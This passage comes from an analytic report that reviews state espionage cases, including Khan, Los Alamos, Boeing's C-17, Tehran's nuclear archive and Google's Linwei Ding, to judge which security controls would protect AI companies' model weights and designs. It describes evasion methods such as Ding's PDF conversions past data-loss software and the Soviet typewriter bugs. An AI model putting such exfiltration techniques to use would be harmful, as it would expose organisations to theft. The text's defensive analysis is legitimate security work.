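| Family or friends recruited them | 10% | 16% | 17% |
| Held no security clearance when they began | 18% | 28% | 43% |
| Succeeded in passing information | 91% | 61% | 72% |
| Spied for five years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |

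Over the whole period, 120 people volunteered and foreign intelligence services recruited only 57. Teaching staff to recognize foreign recruiters would have done little about the volunteers, who went looking for a buyer. They most often began by telephoning or visiting an embassy. The FBI watches the embassies of the countries most likely to want American secrets, so the government has a chance, which a private company lacks, to catch volunteers there.

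The share of people without clearances rose, but most of them were not outsiders getting into guarded sites. Of the 62 people without a clearance, 21 had an accomplice with access, 16 passed unclassified information, and 10 relied on their memory of secrets they had once been allowed to see. Only five stole classified information themselves. One of them, Randy Jeffries, was a messenger at a Washington company that transcribed secret testimony for Congress. In 1985 he took home pages he was supposed to destroy and delivered more than 40 of them to the Soviets. His employer had lied to government auditors about its security. Proper inspections of the company might have stopped him, but guards at the Capitol couldn't have.

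A foreign service can also recruit people before they have access to secrets. Cuban intelligence recruited Marta Velazquez as a graduate student in 1983, and she recruited a fellow student, Ana Montes. Both traveled secretly to Cuba on false passports and practiced for polygraph tests. Montes became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top official on Cuba and reported to Havana for 17 years. A stronger perimeter would not have stopped her, because the agency had hired her to work inside it, but better vetting might have if it had uncovered the trip.

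The public accounts also give some idea of how spies carried information out. For people who began spying after 1990, original documents or photographs make up 30 percent of the media mentioned, and electronic files 28 percent. Memory accounts for 14 percent, up from 5 percent in the earliest group. Herbig warns that much of this data is missing because investigators often hide how a spy worked. Searching people at the door or blocking file copying could in principle have stopped much of this material, though not what people remembered.

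Physical security does little to stop former employees from passing on secrets they remember. Robert Hoffman, a Navy specialist in submarine surveillance, retired in 2011. He then wrote out secrets from memory, saved them on thumb drives and left the drives in a hollow tree in a Virginia park. He thought he was supplying Russia, but he was dealing with the FBI, which had noticed his boasts on social media about a trip to Belarus. Monitoring people who had recently held sensitive jobs worked in this case, where a search on the last day of work would have failed because Hoffman carried the secrets in his memory.

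Jim Nicholson, a CIA officer serving more than 23 years for selling secrets to Russia, resumed dealing with the Russians from prison in 2006 through visits from his son Nathan. Nathan carried out notes on crumpled paper and met Russian officers in several countries, and they paid him $47,000. Nicholson had only old information left to sell, mainly his suspicions about how the CIA had caught him. The prison failed to stop these exchanges, but the FBI was following Nathan, and its surveillance worked.

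Surveillance was the most common known method of detection in the latest group, at 36 percent of the methods mentioned, followed by tips at 22 percent. The methods Herbig describes don't include gate searches. This is weak evidence against such searches, because a spy deterred by one wouldn't appear among the cases.

The database leaves out foreigners who spied in the United States and hackers working from abroad. It also includes people who weren't working for any state. In the latest group, only 78 percent committed what Herbig calls classic espionage, and the rest include people who leaked to the press or broke export laws. She finds the decline in long spying careers heartening, but some of it may be due to late detection. A spy who began in 2005 and was still undetected in 2015 wouldn't be in the database. Velazquez, for example, began spying in 1983, but the public didn't learn about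 her until 2013.

### Counting Chinese espionage

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington lists 224 publicly reported instances of Chinese espionage against the United States since 2000 (from 2000 to 2023, according to EESC, a Lithuanian research center). Among the cases where CSIS could identify the actor and the purpose, 49 percent directly involved Chinese military or government employees, 41 percent private Chinese citizens, and 10 percent other people, usually Americans recruited by Chinese officials. Hacking featured in 46 percent. Commercial technology was the target in 54 percent of incidents and military technology in 29 percent.

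The shares change as CSIS updates the list. An earlier edition, *Survey of Chinese-linked Espionage in the United States Since 2000* (2022), listed 152 incidents and put private citizens at 30 percent. Some of the change may reflect what prosecutors and journalists were paying attention to, a limitation CSIS acknowledges for its numbers generally.

A bigger problem is that the entries differ enormously in size. One covers the 115 American victims of a single Chinese military hacking unit, while another covers a scientist who stole secrets about rice seeds. CSIS also appears to count some events twice. Its entries for June 2012 and February 2013 both describe hackers targeting 23 gas pipeline companies between December 2011 and June 2012. The 46 percent therefore measures how often hacking appears in public reports, not the share of stolen secrets that left over a network.

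The survey also excludes thefts from American firms operating in China, attempts to smuggle controlled goods, and more than 1,200 intellectual property lawsuits. Many of those lawsuits could involve insiders, so including them might considerably change the shares of theft attributed to people and to networks.

CSIS calls hacking China's preferred method, while Tromblay (2025), in *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, considers insiders the most damaging route of Chinese economic espionage. These claims are compatible because a hacker can try hundreds of companies in the time it takes to recruit one engineer, but the engineer can explain which files matter and why earlier designs failed.

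### Khan and the centrifuge designs

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, supplied both the files and an explanation of them. In 1972 he joined FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm that worked for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. Khan didn't have the clearance to move freely around Urenco's guarded plant at Almelo, but his employer let him visit it anyway. In 1974 he spent more than two weeks there translating German documents on an advanced centrifuge.

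India tested a nuclear device that year, and Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his help. Dutch authorities grew suspicious of him, and in late 1975 FDO moved him away from centrifuge work. He left for Pakistan that December, knowing the designs and the companies that made the parts. Pakistan built its enrichment program on this knowledge and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. By then Khan was running a network that sold centrifuge technology abroad.

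The supplier list was very useful because a centrifuge spins so fast that ordinary workshops can't make many of its parts. With the list, Pakistan knew which companies to approach.

A higher fence at Almelo would not have stopped Khan, because he was invited in. A guard with an accurate list of cleared people and the authority to turn everyone else away might have kept him out of the plant, but Khan also handled centrifuge documents at FDO. Compartmentalization was the most important control, yet FDO gave the job of translating to Khan, who could understand everything he translated.

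A Dutch court convicted Khan in 1983 of trying to obtain more secrets by letter, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because the authorities hadn't properly served him with a summons. He was in Pakistan throughout. Prosecution deters an insider much less if the state that benefits from his theft will let him live there.

### The American weapons laboratories

Los Alamos was still fenced in the 1990s, when the United States concluded that China had obtained some of the most sensitive American warhead secrets. In 1995 a Chinese source gave the CIA documents that included details of the W-88, a compact thermonuclear warhead. A House committee led by Representative Christopher Cox reported in 1999 that China had stolen design information on the W-88 and several other warheads, and that Chinese spies had penetrated the weapons laboratories.

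The intelligence agencies were more cautious in their damage assessment that year. They agreed that espionage had given China classified information and had probably sped up its weapons program. But China had also learned from published material, contact with foreign scientists and its own research, and the agencies, like historians of the Soviet bomb, couldn't say how much each had contributed.

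Nobody has publicly shown how the W-88 information got out. Investigators concentrated on Los Alamos, although hundreds of recipients elsewhere in the government and its contractors had received documents containing similar details. Without knowing the route, we can't say which control failed. Better security at Los Alamos would not have prevented a leak from a contractor's filing cabinet, for example.

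A presidential advisory panel under former senator Warren Rudman reviewed the laboratories' security more broadly. Its 1999 report, *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst*, blamed the Energy Department's bureaucracy and a culture that didn't take security seriously. One example was that simple repairs to doors and locks had taken years. Physical protection was therefore part of the problem, but the panel's main complaint was that nobody was clearly responsible for fixing anything. Any extra fencing would have been run by the same managers. Congress responded to the report by creating a semi-independent agency to run the weapons complex.

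Investigators of the W-88 leak settled on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American scientist at Los Alamos. Prosecutors charged him with 59 counts of mishandling information but never with espionage, and nobody has proved that he gave secrets to China. He spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, before pleading guilty to one count in September 2000. The judge apologized to him for how the government had treated him.

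Lee's admitted conduct still shows how isolation can fail. Los Alamos kept classified and unclassified computing apart, but Lee could use both. He moved a large collection of nuclear weapons files from the classified system to the unclassified one and copied data onto portable tapes, several of which investigators never found. He said he had destroyed them. He acted alone, and the laboratory didn't notice for years. The fence couldn't stop him, and neither could separating the systems as long as one user could move files between them. Blocking such transfers, or requiring a second person to approve them, would have stopped him.

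*The Los Alamos Club* (2022), a report by Strider, a company that sells intelligence on state-backed economic espionage, described how knowledge can also leave a laboratory when its scientists move abroad. It counted at least 162 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos and went to China between 1987 and 2021 to do research. Only 15 had been permanent staff, and Chinese talent programs had recruited 13 of them. Strider argued that the returnees had helped China develop military technologies such as hypersonic missiles and warheads that penetrate deep into the ground.

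Strider doesn't accuse most of these people of stealing anything. Many did unclassified work as visitors or postdoctoral researchers, and a scientist who takes a better job is entitled to bring general skills. But for a laboratory worried about losing its lead, their leaving can have much the same effect as theft. A secure perimeter doesn't prevent this. Limits on hiring foreigners or on where former employees can work might, but they would also drive away people the laboratory wants. Paying researchers more to stay might be the cheapest security measure.

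### Two routes to the same aircraft

China targeted Boeing's C-17 military transport through both an insider and computer networks. The insider was Dongfan Chung, a Boeing engineer charged in 2008. According to CSIS, prosecutors determined that he had acted on Chinese orders since at least 1979 and had stolen secrets about the C-17, the Space Shuttle and the Delta IV rocket. Investigators found hundreds of thousands of pages of company documents in his home. Most were on paper, so regular bag searches at Boeing's exits might have caught him, and his case is one of the better arguments for physical security.

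Su Bin, a Chinese businessman in the aviation industry, and two Chinese military officers carried out the network theft. Su supplied the expertise and the officers did the hacking, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors’ Computer Systems*. Their conspiracy ran from October 2008 to March 2014.

The hackers apparently began with email. In Nextgov's *Chinese man accused of nicking data on C-17 U.S. military cargo plane* (2014), an FBI agent describes the general method as sending a message with a link to malicious code, but public accounts don't establish exactly how the hackers first got into Boeing. Courthouse News says they began targeting the company in 2009, and Defense News' *Chinese businessman pleads guilty of spying on F-35 and F-22* (2016) quotes an email that dates the first successful entry to January 2010.

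That month, one of the officers sent Su long lists of the files he could see. The Washington Times (2014) reported that one list closely matched the folders on Boeing's computers, which convinced the FBI that the C-17 data had come directly from there. The Justice Department's *Government's Response to Defendant Su Bin's Position with Respect to Sentencing* (2016) describes Su going through one list of 1,467 pages and highlighting 146 files or folders worth stealing. He also translated stolen documents and showed some of the C-17 material to experts in China. Hackers who break into an unfamiliar company's network don't know which files are valuable, and Su could tell them without entering Boeing's building.

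The hackers claimed to have taken about 65 gigabytes on the C-17. Press reports of the criminal complaint put the number of files at 630,000, while prosecutors at sentencing cited a claim of 85,000. Both numbers came from the hackers, who were reporting to Chinese military intelligence and had reason to impress it. The prosecutors' estimate of the financial loss was much better supported. They calculated that just seven C-17 technical documents had cost about $1.9 million to produce. A defense expert put the figure at about $742,000 but hadn't examined the documents.

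A single stolen file can be worth far more than its size suggests. According to the same Justice Department filing, the group also took the flight test plan for the F-35 fighter, which had required nearly 60,000 hours of skilled work.

The thieves routed the stolen data through rented or hijacked computers in several countries to hide its destination. According to an email quoted in Defense News, the data ended up at a workstation in Hong Kong or Macau, where a courier collected it and carried it into mainland China. American guards had no chance to search the courier because the pickup took place overseas.

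OODA Loop, drawing on a book by the journalist Jim Sciutto, says the hackers spent three years inside Boeing's network before anyone discovered them. Filtering email, separating design files from the office network and watching for unusual transfers might have shortened that time, but a stronger perimeter around Boeing's buildings would not have.

It's less clear whether isolation failed. The hackers wrote that the C-17 files were on a "secret network" that was "normally physically isolated" and could be connected only after project staff had verified a code. If so, they presumably waited until an employee opened the connection. A network that staff regularly connect to others doesn't have an air gap. The hackers may also have exaggerated Boeing's security. Nextgov found no evidence that any of the data was classified, so the "secret network" may have been an ordinary restricted area of Boeing's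 systems.

A limit on outbound data designed to protect very large files would have given almost no protection to documents and designs. At one megabyte per second, a two-terabyte AI model would take about 23 days to transfer, but 65 gigabytes would take about 18 hours. The data the group stole on the F-22 fighter, about 220 megabytes according to The Washington Times, would have taken less than four minutes.

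Su received a sentence of 46 months and a $10,000 fine. The two officers were in China.

### Larger campaigns

Su's group was small, but the Chinese military's Unit 61398 broke into at least 115 American organizations between 2006 and early 2013, according to CSIS's survey. Mandiant, the security firm that exposed the unit, reported that the unit's hackers typically got in with deceptive emails and that they took 6.5 terabytes of data from one victim over ten months.

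That averages about a quarter of a megabyte per second, well below the one-megabyte limit in the example above. At that rate, stealing a two-terabyte model would take about three months. The case shows that terabytes can be stolen quietly. A victim that doesn't check its outgoing traffic for ten months will miss a transfer at any speed, which supports the SL5 draft's requirement for a cap that works even if nobody is watching.

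Hackers can also steal information that helps a foreign service recruit people. In 2014 and 2015, Chinese hackers took federal employees' records from the Office of Personnel Management, including security clearance files. These files can list a person's debts, foreign relatives and past drug use, which a foreign service could use to decide whom to approach and what to offer or threaten. The intruders used login details stolen from a contractor, so the office's walls were irrelevant. Requiring a second proof of identity, such as a physical card, was the control most likely to have mattered. The theft may also have made every guarded site in the government more vulnerable, because China learned who worked there and what might persuade them.

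Many of the intrusions on the CSIS list hit networks that the government considered less sensitive. In 2006, hackers took 10 to 20 terabytes of data from the Defense Department's main unclassified network and passwords from the State Department's unclassified one. That fits the view that isolating classified networks pushed remote thieves toward easier targets. But the government may also be more willing to disclose the loss of unclassified data, so the pattern is only suggestive. The list also includes a 2012 report that hackers had stolen classified information about the F-35.

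### How secrets cross an air gap

The best-known breach of isolated military networks began in 2008, when someone plugged an infected flash drive into a laptop at an American base in the Middle East. The malware, which researchers called agent.btz, spread to classified and unclassified systems at Central Command, the headquarters for American forces in the region. William Lynn, then the deputy defense secretary, made the case public in a 2010 article in Foreign Affairs. He blamed a foreign intelligence agency without naming it, and many press accounts have pointed to Russia.

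The air gap meant that troops needed flash drives to move files between networks, and a drive carried the infection across it. The person with the drive was presumably allowed on the base, so a stronger perimeter would have helped only if guards had confiscated drives that people needed for their work. The important control was on the computers, and in November 2008 the Pentagon banned removable drives. Cleaning up the infection took about 14 months.

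Once inside, agent.btz still needed another drive or an accidental link between networks to send anything back. Lynn didn't disclose what secrets, if any, got out, so the known infection of classified networks isn't proof of a theft from them.

The ban on drives left other ways to copy files. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, used a rewritable CD to take hundreds of thousands of documents from a classified network. Manning gave them to WikiLeaks, which published them. Herbig classes the case as a leak. The network was not connected to the internet, but an analyst could open a vast number of documents unrelated to the job and copy them to a disc. Limiting either access to documents or the ability to write to discs would have reduced the damage.

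Joshua Schulte, who helped write the CIA's hacking tools, copied a large collection of them from an isolated agency network in 2016 and gave it to WikiLeaks, which began publishing it as Vault 7 in March 2017. Schulte had fallen out with colleagues and managers. Nobody has shown that a foreign state directed him, so this counts as an insider leak rather than state theft. A court sentenced him to 40 years in prison in 2024, partly for possessing images of child sexual abuse.

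An internal CIA review estimated that Schulte had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The agency knew too little about its own network to give a narrower range. Staff had shared administrator passwords, and the CIA had no effective controls on removable drives. The reviewers admitted that if a foreign state had taken the tools and kept quiet, the CIA might still not know. Schulte worked inside a guarded building, so he didn't need to break in. Promptly and completely cutting off his access after the dispute would have done more to prevent the theft than adding guards, though a thorough search for drives at the exit might also have stopped him.

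Isolation is still useful despite these failures. Lee, Manning and Schulte were all employees with access, and agent.btz needed somebody to carry a drive. A remote attacker targeting a properly isolated network has to find a person or a device to cross the gap, which is much harder to repeat than sending an email. The Washington Times reported that the FBI thought Su's group had compromised 32 projects. To get the same material from isolated networks, China might have needed an insider or an infected device for many of those projects, and each attempt would have given somebody another chance to report it.

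China might have found such an insider. Su did business with American aerospace companies and traveled in and out of the United States for years, so he could have looked for employees willing to help, as Chung had been. But an insider can go to prison, as Chung did, while the officers who broke into Boeing's network ran no such risk as long as they stayed in China.

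## Theft by physical entry and close surveillance

Employees and hackers carried out most of the publicly known state thefts. But as at nuclear sites, guards may have kept other thieves out.

Guards can prevent thefts without catching anyone, because a spy service may not even try to get past them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a foreign service wants secrets from 20 similar sites, ten of which have guards. A burglary has a 60 percent chance of success at an unguarded site and 5 percent at a guarded one, while recruiting an employee has a 20 percent chance at either. If the service picks the better option at each site, it burgles the ten unguarded sites and gets secrets from about six, then recruits at the ten guarded sites and gets secrets from about two. Investigators at the guarded sites would find two insider thefts and no attempted break-ins, but without guards those sites would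 have suffered about six thefts.

The record at guarded sites can't settle whether fortification stops theft, so cases where valuable secrets had little protection are more informative. The Manhattan Project's university laboratories had no known burglaries, but a warehouse in Tehran was burgled.

### The Iranian nuclear archive

On the night of January 31, 2018, agents of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, broke into a warehouse and stole part of the archive of Iran's nuclear weapons program. *The Iran Nuclear Archive* (Arnold, Bunn and colleagues, 2019) describes records from roughly 1999 to 2003, including warhead designs, that Iran had kept in hundreds of indexed binders.

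Iran relied mainly on secrecy to protect the archive, and very few officials knew where it was. The Israeli government's *PM Netanyahu presents conclusive proof of Iranian secret nuclear weapons program* (2018), a transcript of the speech that revealed the theft, compares the building to a dilapidated warehouse. Ynetnews' *Iran's great nuclear deception* describes an outer iron door with an alarm and cameras, a second iron door inside, and 32 safes, each 2.7 meters tall. But nobody guarded the building overnight. Israel Hayom (2018), relaying a New York Times account, says the guards arrived at 7 a.m. Spyscape, a popular spy-history site, suggests that round-the-clock guards might have alerted the neighbors that the building held something valuable. That is plausible, and it would mean that Iran gave up overnight guards to keep the archive secret, which left it with little protection once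 the secret got out.

Mossad spent two years planning the operation, its former director Yossi Cohen said in an interview (BBC News, *Israel ex-top spy reveals Mossad operations against Iran*). The agents rehearsed in a replica building abroad, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point. Proto Thema, a Greek news site, reports that they had six hours and 29 minutes to disable the alarms, get through the doors, cut open safes with torches and leave Tehran.

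The agents left the warehouse at 4:59 with about half a ton of material. According to Ynetnews, this was 114 folders containing more than 55,000 pages, and 182 discs. ProPublica reports that two trucks carried it to Azerbaijan. About 12,000 Iranian security personnel joined the search, but they may have been too late even if they had found the trucks. Euronews (2021) reports that the agents had scanned many of the documents and that Mossad received most of the material electronically before the originals left Iran.

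The safes slowed the agents down. Ynetnews reports that they had time to open fewer than ten, and at that pace opening all 32 would have taken more than 20 hours. A guard who responded within an hour of the break-in might have limited them to one or two. Because nobody was coming until morning, the safes only reduced how much the agents could take. An AI company would need a much faster response, since an unencrypted two-terabyte model takes about 33 minutes to copy at one gigabyte per second.

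The agents also seem to have known which safes to open. They left many alone and concentrated on those holding the black binders with the most important designs. None of these accounts explains how they knew. If an insider told Mossad, Iran needed better control of its staff as well as a night guard.

Most of what outsiders know about the raid comes from Israel, which had reasons to impress its enemies and to hide its sources. Ynetnews' *Mossad welded its way into Iranian nuclear trove warehouse* reports that the government invited three reporters to see some of the documents. BBC News notes that Israel's military censors would have cleared Cohen's interview. Cohen spoke of cracking more than 30 safes, which is hard to reconcile with the other count of fewer than ten. Israeli officials told Arnold and colleagues that Israel had taken about 20 percent of the archive, which fits the lower count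 better.

Iran at first called it "laughably absurd" that it would leave sensitive information in a random warehouse. Arnold and colleagues couldn't authenticate the documents, partly because they saw only a selection and none of them read Farsi, but they found the case for the archive's authenticity convincing. Iran International's *In Last Speech, Beleaguered Rouhani Admits Israel Stole Nuclear Archive* reports that in August 2021 Hassan Rouhani, then Iran's president, admitted that Israeli agents had stolen nuclear secrets. Worthy News' *Rouhani confirms Israeli heist of Iran’s nuclear archive* reports that he said he wasn't commenting on whether the documents were authentic. Both governments therefore say the theft happened, but the details of how the agents did it still depend on Israel's account.

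### The bugged typewriters in Moscow

The US embassy in Moscow had Marine guards inside, yet for about eight years Soviet intelligence could read some of what its staff typed. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), a history published by the National Security Agency (NSA), describes how the agency uncovered this in 1984 through an operation called Project Gunman.

The Americans began looking for bugs after a warning from the French, who had found one in a teleprinter at their own Moscow embassy in January 1983, according to the Crypto Museum. President Reagan approved a plan to replace the American embassy's electronic equipment, and the NSA shipped about 11 tons of it home under the pretense of an upgrade. On July 23, 1984, a technician working alone in a trailer noticed an extra coil in a typewriter's power switch. He X-rayed the whole machine and found circuits hidden in a metal bar.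 Investigators eventually found bugs in 16 typewriters, 13 from Moscow and three from the consulate in Leningrad.

The typewriters were IBM Selectrics, which print with a ball that turns to bring the right character over the ribbon. Small metal arms control the ball, and each character moves them in a different combination. The Soviets fitted six arms with magnets and hid sensors in the bar to detect the magnets' movement. The bug turned each keystroke into a four-bit code, stored up to eight codes, and sent them in a short radio burst to a listening post nearby. Four bits allow only 16 codes, so some characters presumably shared one, and the listeners had to use probabilities to work out which character had been typed.

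Maneki says there was no sign that any American had helped. Soviet intelligence most likely installed the bugs while Soviet customs held the typewriters on their way to the embassy. NSA engineers estimated that a skilled technician could install them in half an hour. In that case, the Marines couldn't have prevented it, because embassy staff would have brought in the typewriters with the bugs already inside.

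Emission shielding would probably have made these bugs almost useless, because each could store only eight characters and needed its radio to send them out. A modern implant can store far more and keep the data until someone takes the machine away for repair, so a shielded site also has to control what equipment leaves.

Distance would have helped less than shielding. In open air, a radio signal at ten times the distance has a hundredth of the power, a loss of 20 decibels, and a listener can make up for some of that with a better antenna. The SL5 draft requires a loss of 100 decibels around server racks. The embassy also couldn't move its neighbors away, though an AI company building in its own country could buy the surrounding land.

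Inspections missed the bugs in the typewriters for years. In 1978 a technician examined the machines but X-rayed only the power components, where he expected any changes to be. The bugs then in use ran on batteries, so he missed them. The Soviets could also switch the bugs off during a search, and they hid the signals in the frequencies of local television stations. The NSA finally found the bugs by taking the typewriters out of the embassy and comparing complete X-rays of them with X-rays of clean equipment.

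The embassy could have stopped the attack much more cheaply by keeping its typewriters out of the hands of Soviet customs. The NSA sent the replacements as diplomatic cargo, in bags the Soviets couldn't copy and crates with microscopic marks on the staples. As far as the NSA knows, nobody tampered with them. The Soviets already took similar care with their own machines, banning electric typewriters for classified work and sending manual ones to their embassies in diplomatic pouches.

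Nobody could say how much the bugs had revealed. The State Department routinely destroyed its records every two years, so the FBI couldn't find out who had used the typewriters.

### The car outside the chemical weapons watchdog

Soviet intelligence had to get a device into the embassy. In 2018, officers of the GRU, Russian military intelligence, tried to spy on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague from outside its building. The OPCW was investigating a nerve agent attack on the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England and a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria.

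Four Russian officers arrived in April on diplomatic passports and rented a car. They loaded the trunk with equipment for breaking into Wi-Fi networks, covered the antenna with a coat and parked at a hotel next to the OPCW's headquarters. Dutch military intelligence, working with the British, stopped them on April 13, before they got into the network, and expelled them the same day. The Dutch published photographs of the equipment that October, and Russia called the visit routine.

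US prosecutors charged the four officers and three others in the same month. They said the GRU sent teams abroad when remote hacking failed or didn't give enough access. In 2016, for instance, GRU officers broke into hotel Wi-Fi in Lausanne, Switzerland, and used it to reach the laptop of a Canadian anti-doping official. This supports the view that a state will send people to the target when it can't get in remotely. But protecting the official's headquarters wouldn't have prevented this attack, because it happened at a hotel.

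Shielding could have kept the OPCW's Wi-Fi signals inside the building, but banning wireless connections on the sensitive network would have blocked this attack for much less money. A search of the offices would have found nothing, since the equipment was in a car outside. Setting the building well back on its own land would have helped by leaving a listener fewer ordinary places to park. The OPCW's guards had no authority over a hotel's parking lot, so it took a government that was watching the officers to stop them. A private company would need similar help from a government, wherever it builds.

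### The activists at Y-12

The Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which enriched uranium for the Manhattan Project, had much stronger protection than the warehouse in Tehran. Before dawn on July 28, 2012, three peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun named Megan Rice, cut through its fences. They walked up to the building that stores much of America's weapons-grade uranium, painted slogans on it, splashed it with blood and hammered on the wall.

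The Energy Department's inspector general found that the fence alarms had gone off, but guards were used to false alarms, and the camera they needed to check them had been broken for months. Some guards heard the hammering but assumed it was maintenance work. When an officer arrived, he didn't immediately treat the three intruders as a threat. Guards would probably have ignored an alarm on another fence too. Repairing the camera and responding to every alarm would have been a better use of the money.

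The activists didn't try to steal anything. They had hammers and bolt cutters, and they were still outside a heavily built concrete store, far from reaching the uranium. Their protest is good evidence that the perimeter failed, but it provides little evidence about whether the building would have stopped a thief with better tools.

Reaching the outside wall may be more useful to someone who wants information than to someone who wants uranium, because a person next to an office could leave a microphone or an antenna there. The activists at Y-12 had enough time at the wall to plant such a device. Keeping people away from the outside of the building therefore matters more for an AI laboratory than the harmless outcome at Y-12 suggests.

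### The minimum these cases support

An AI company that fears a leading state needs someone who can respond, even at night, before an intruder opens the container or copies the file. For that, the alarms have to work and guards have to take them seriously. The company also needs to protect equipment on its way to the site, inspect it before use, and prevent anyone parked outside from picking up radio signals from sensitive rooms.

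This is well short of a military base. A single night watchman might have disrupted the raid in Tehran, although Mossad had two years to plan and would probably have adapted, perhaps by trying to recruit him. Y-12 had armed guards, but their weapons made little difference once they had misread the alarms. None of these intruders tried to fight their way in, so we can't tell from these cases whether soldiers would stop an armed raid, or whether the prospect of meeting them has already discouraged one.

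These cases provide even less evidence about bunkers. Iran built its Fordow enrichment plant under a mountain, which Ynetnews calls extremely resistant to bombs, but the mountain could not protect plans stored elsewhere. According to the Israeli government, the documents Israel took from the warehouse, which had no night guard, included an original blueprint of Fordow.

The public record of close surveillance is also especially thin. RAND included a few advanced state techniques in its list for AI companies because several experts vouched for cases that aren't public. The typewriter bugs were discovered only because the French had found a different bug first.

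## What has been taken from AI companies, and how

The best-documented thefts from AI companies took place through computers, without a burglar or a hidden microphone. A Google engineer uploaded files from his work laptop. Hackers got into an OpenAI discussion forum and, in 2026, into a startup that runs AI models for other companies. The White House also accuses China of copying the abilities of American models by sending them huge numbers of questions. Of these cases, only the engineer's went to trial, and the judge ruled that prosecutors hadn't proved he meant to help the Chinese state.

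### Linwei Ding's uploads

Linwei Ding moved to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree and worked for several Silicon Valley companies before Google hired him in 2019, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. He helped develop the software for Google's supercomputing data centers, a job that gave him access to confidential information about the centers' hardware and software and the AI models they ran.

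Ding began copying files to a personal Google Cloud account on May 21, 2022, according to *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft of Artificial Intelligence-Related Trade*, the Justice Department's March 2024 announcement of the first charges. He copied material from Google's documents into the Notes application on his company MacBook, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those. Prosecutors said this method evaded Google's software for catching confidential data leaving its network, presumably because the new PDFs no longer looked like the original files.

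Prosecutors first said he took more than 500 files. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National in Relation to Alleged Plan to Steal* raised the count to more than 1,000 in February 2025. After the trial, prosecutors put the total at 1,255 documents and roughly 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Press reports often give a figure of 2,000 pages, which seems to cover only the material prosecutors considered trade secrets.

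The secrets concerned the machines that train and run AI models, including the design of Google's own AI chips, the software that lets thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer, and a custom network card. Some of the chip blueprints were meant to give Google an advantage over Amazon and Microsoft and make it less dependent on Nvidia, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Prosecutors didn't list model weights among the stolen secrets. A buyer of these files would still have needed chip factories and skilled engineers to use them.

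In June 2022, about three weeks after the first upload, the head of a Chinese startup emailed Ding about a job as its chief technology officer. Ding spent nearly five months in China that winter and joined meetings to raise money for the startup. Prosecutors said potential investors were told that he owned 20 percent of it. By the end of May 2023, he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, to develop software for training large AI models. In one document, the company claimed experience with Google's computing platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it."

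In December 2023, while Ding was in China, another Google employee scanned his badge at the entrance to a Google building to make him appear to be at work. Mint describes the helper as an intern who did this several times. A guard who compared faces with badge photographs might have discovered that Ding was absent, but too late to prevent the theft, because he had finished his uploads that spring.

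That same month, less than two weeks before he resigned, Ding downloaded the files from his cloud account to his own computer. Google detected and reported the copying, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. But by the time the company was close to catching him, about 19 months had passed since the first upload.

A search at the exit wouldn't have found anything, because Ding sent the files out over the network. As with the documents stolen from Boeing, a limit on outbound data wouldn't have helped much either, especially since he spread his uploads over a year. Google could have stopped this method by preventing work laptops from uploading to personal accounts, or reduced the loss by letting Ding open fewer files. The isolated network in the SL5 draft would also have blocked the uploads, but only if Google had kept its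 chip and data center designs there. A company that isolated only its weights would still be open to this theft.

### What the court decided about China's role

A federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The jury took three hours to decide, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Economic espionage, unlike theft of trade secrets, requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government.

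Prosecutors' main evidence of a link to the Chinese government came from late 2023, when Ding applied to a government-sponsored talent program in Shanghai and wrote that he would help bring China's computing infrastructure up to the international level. He also intended to help two entities controlled by the Chinese government with an AI supercomputer and custom chips, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage And Theft Of Confidential*. His lawyer says in Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents.

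Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions on August 20, 2026, largely because the prosecutors' evidence about the Chinese government concerned events months after the thefts. They had told the jury that Ding committed those thefts between May 2022 and April 2023. Chhabria had warned them at a hearing that he found it very hard to infer what Ding intended in April from what he did in September or October. Prosecutors pointed to the download in December 2023, which came after Ding had made those plans, but the judge replied that they hadn't presented it to the jury as a theft.

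Chhabria wrote in his order that nothing at the trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding intended to give trade secrets to anyone in the government. In Chhabria's view, the evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding wanted "to make money off the Chinese government" (quoted in MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

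Ding's remaining convictions are for stealing Google's secrets. Nobody proved in court that the Chinese government asked for them or received them. Chhabria found the evidence too weak for a jury to conclude that Ding had meant to help the government, but he didn't find that the government had no role.

On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, though each count carried a maximum of ten years. He also ordered two years of supervised release and about $189,000 in restitution. Mint reports an additional fine of $25,000, while Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports $2,500. The defense had asked for three months of home confinement, which the judge considered too light for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort" to steal from Google.

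Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

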